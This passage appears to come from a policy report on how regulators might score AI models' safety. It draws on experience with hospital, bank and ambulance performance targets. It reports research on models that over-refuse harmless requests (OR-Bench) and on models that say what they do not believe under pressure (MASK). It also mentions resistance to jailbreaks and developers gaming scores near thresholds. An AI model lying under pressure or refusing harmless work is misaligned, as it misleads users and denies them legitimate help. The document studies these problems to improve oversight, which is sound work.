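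| Resisting jailbreaks | 80 | 60 |
| Average | 65 | 76 |

The newer model passes and the older one fails, even though jailbreaks work twice as often on the newer model. The proposal for the EU derives the weights by principal component analysis, which could make this worse by giving more weight to the three tests whose scores rise together with capability.

A safety test that correlates strongly with capability can still be useful. A model that knows more about medicine gives fewer dangerous answers to patients, and the patients benefit whether or not the developer was trying to improve safety. But a more capable model can also do more harm when someone misuses it, so a regulator has to know which kind of safety a score measures. The correlations came from the models available in 2024 and could change if developers trained later models differently.

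Later tests have tried to separate honesty from accuracy. In 2025, Ren and colleagues published MASK, which first establishes what a model believes and then pressures it to say something else, so a model that is merely wrong doesn't count as dishonest. Larger models were more accurate on this test but not more honest. Tests of refusal have the opposite weakness. Justin Cui and colleagues built OR-Bench, a collection of harmless requests that sound dangerous, and found that models that refused more of the truly harmful requests also tended to refuse more of the harmless ones.

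A regulator could correct for capability by scoring each model relative to others of similar capability. This would compare developers' safety work fairly, but a pass mark for release should depend on how well the safeguards work. If similar models resist 50% of jailbreaks and a new one resists 60%, its developer has done well, but the model may still be too dangerous to release.

### Why some scores worked better than others

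Independent data made the biggest difference. Hospitals reported better results than their patients did, and banks and nursing homes reported better results than default rates and payroll records supported. Self-reported figures can still reflect real progress, as those on hospital waiting times did, but they are a poor basis for deciding whether someone has just reached a threshold. Outside data aren't enough if the organisation that combines them depends on those it scores, as the World Bank did.

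Whether good results can offset bad ones determines where organisations put their effort. English ambulance services couldn't use good results elsewhere to make up for badly missing a key target, and they improved far more on the key 8-minute response target than on the minor measures. But they also manipulated the figures for that target. A minimum score for each important danger therefore needs the most careful auditing, because a developer just short of the minimum has the most to gain from manipulating its results.

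Lower stakes would reduce gaming, but possibly also the benefits. Wales had the same 8-minute ambulance target as England but no star ratings, and when its ambulance service missed the target, the government lowered the required share of calls from 75% to 65% and then to 60%. Bevan and Hamblin argue that published scores change behaviour mainly when a bad one damages an organisation's reputation, and that any score taken seriously enough to do this will also encourage gaming. They therefore want measures against gaming built in from the start.

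Revising a threshold also works better when organisations have time to prepare. The English government announced in 2000 that the maximum wait for a planned admission would fall from 18 months to 6 by the end of 2005. Propper and colleagues suggest that this gave hospitals a reason to reorganise instead of looking for quick fixes. The American agency kept the same cut-offs for nursing homes' health measures for years and then had to downgrade many homes at once. An AI regulator could announce years ahead how many hours of expert attack a model's safeguards must withstand, and still replace the attacks as developers learned to stop them.
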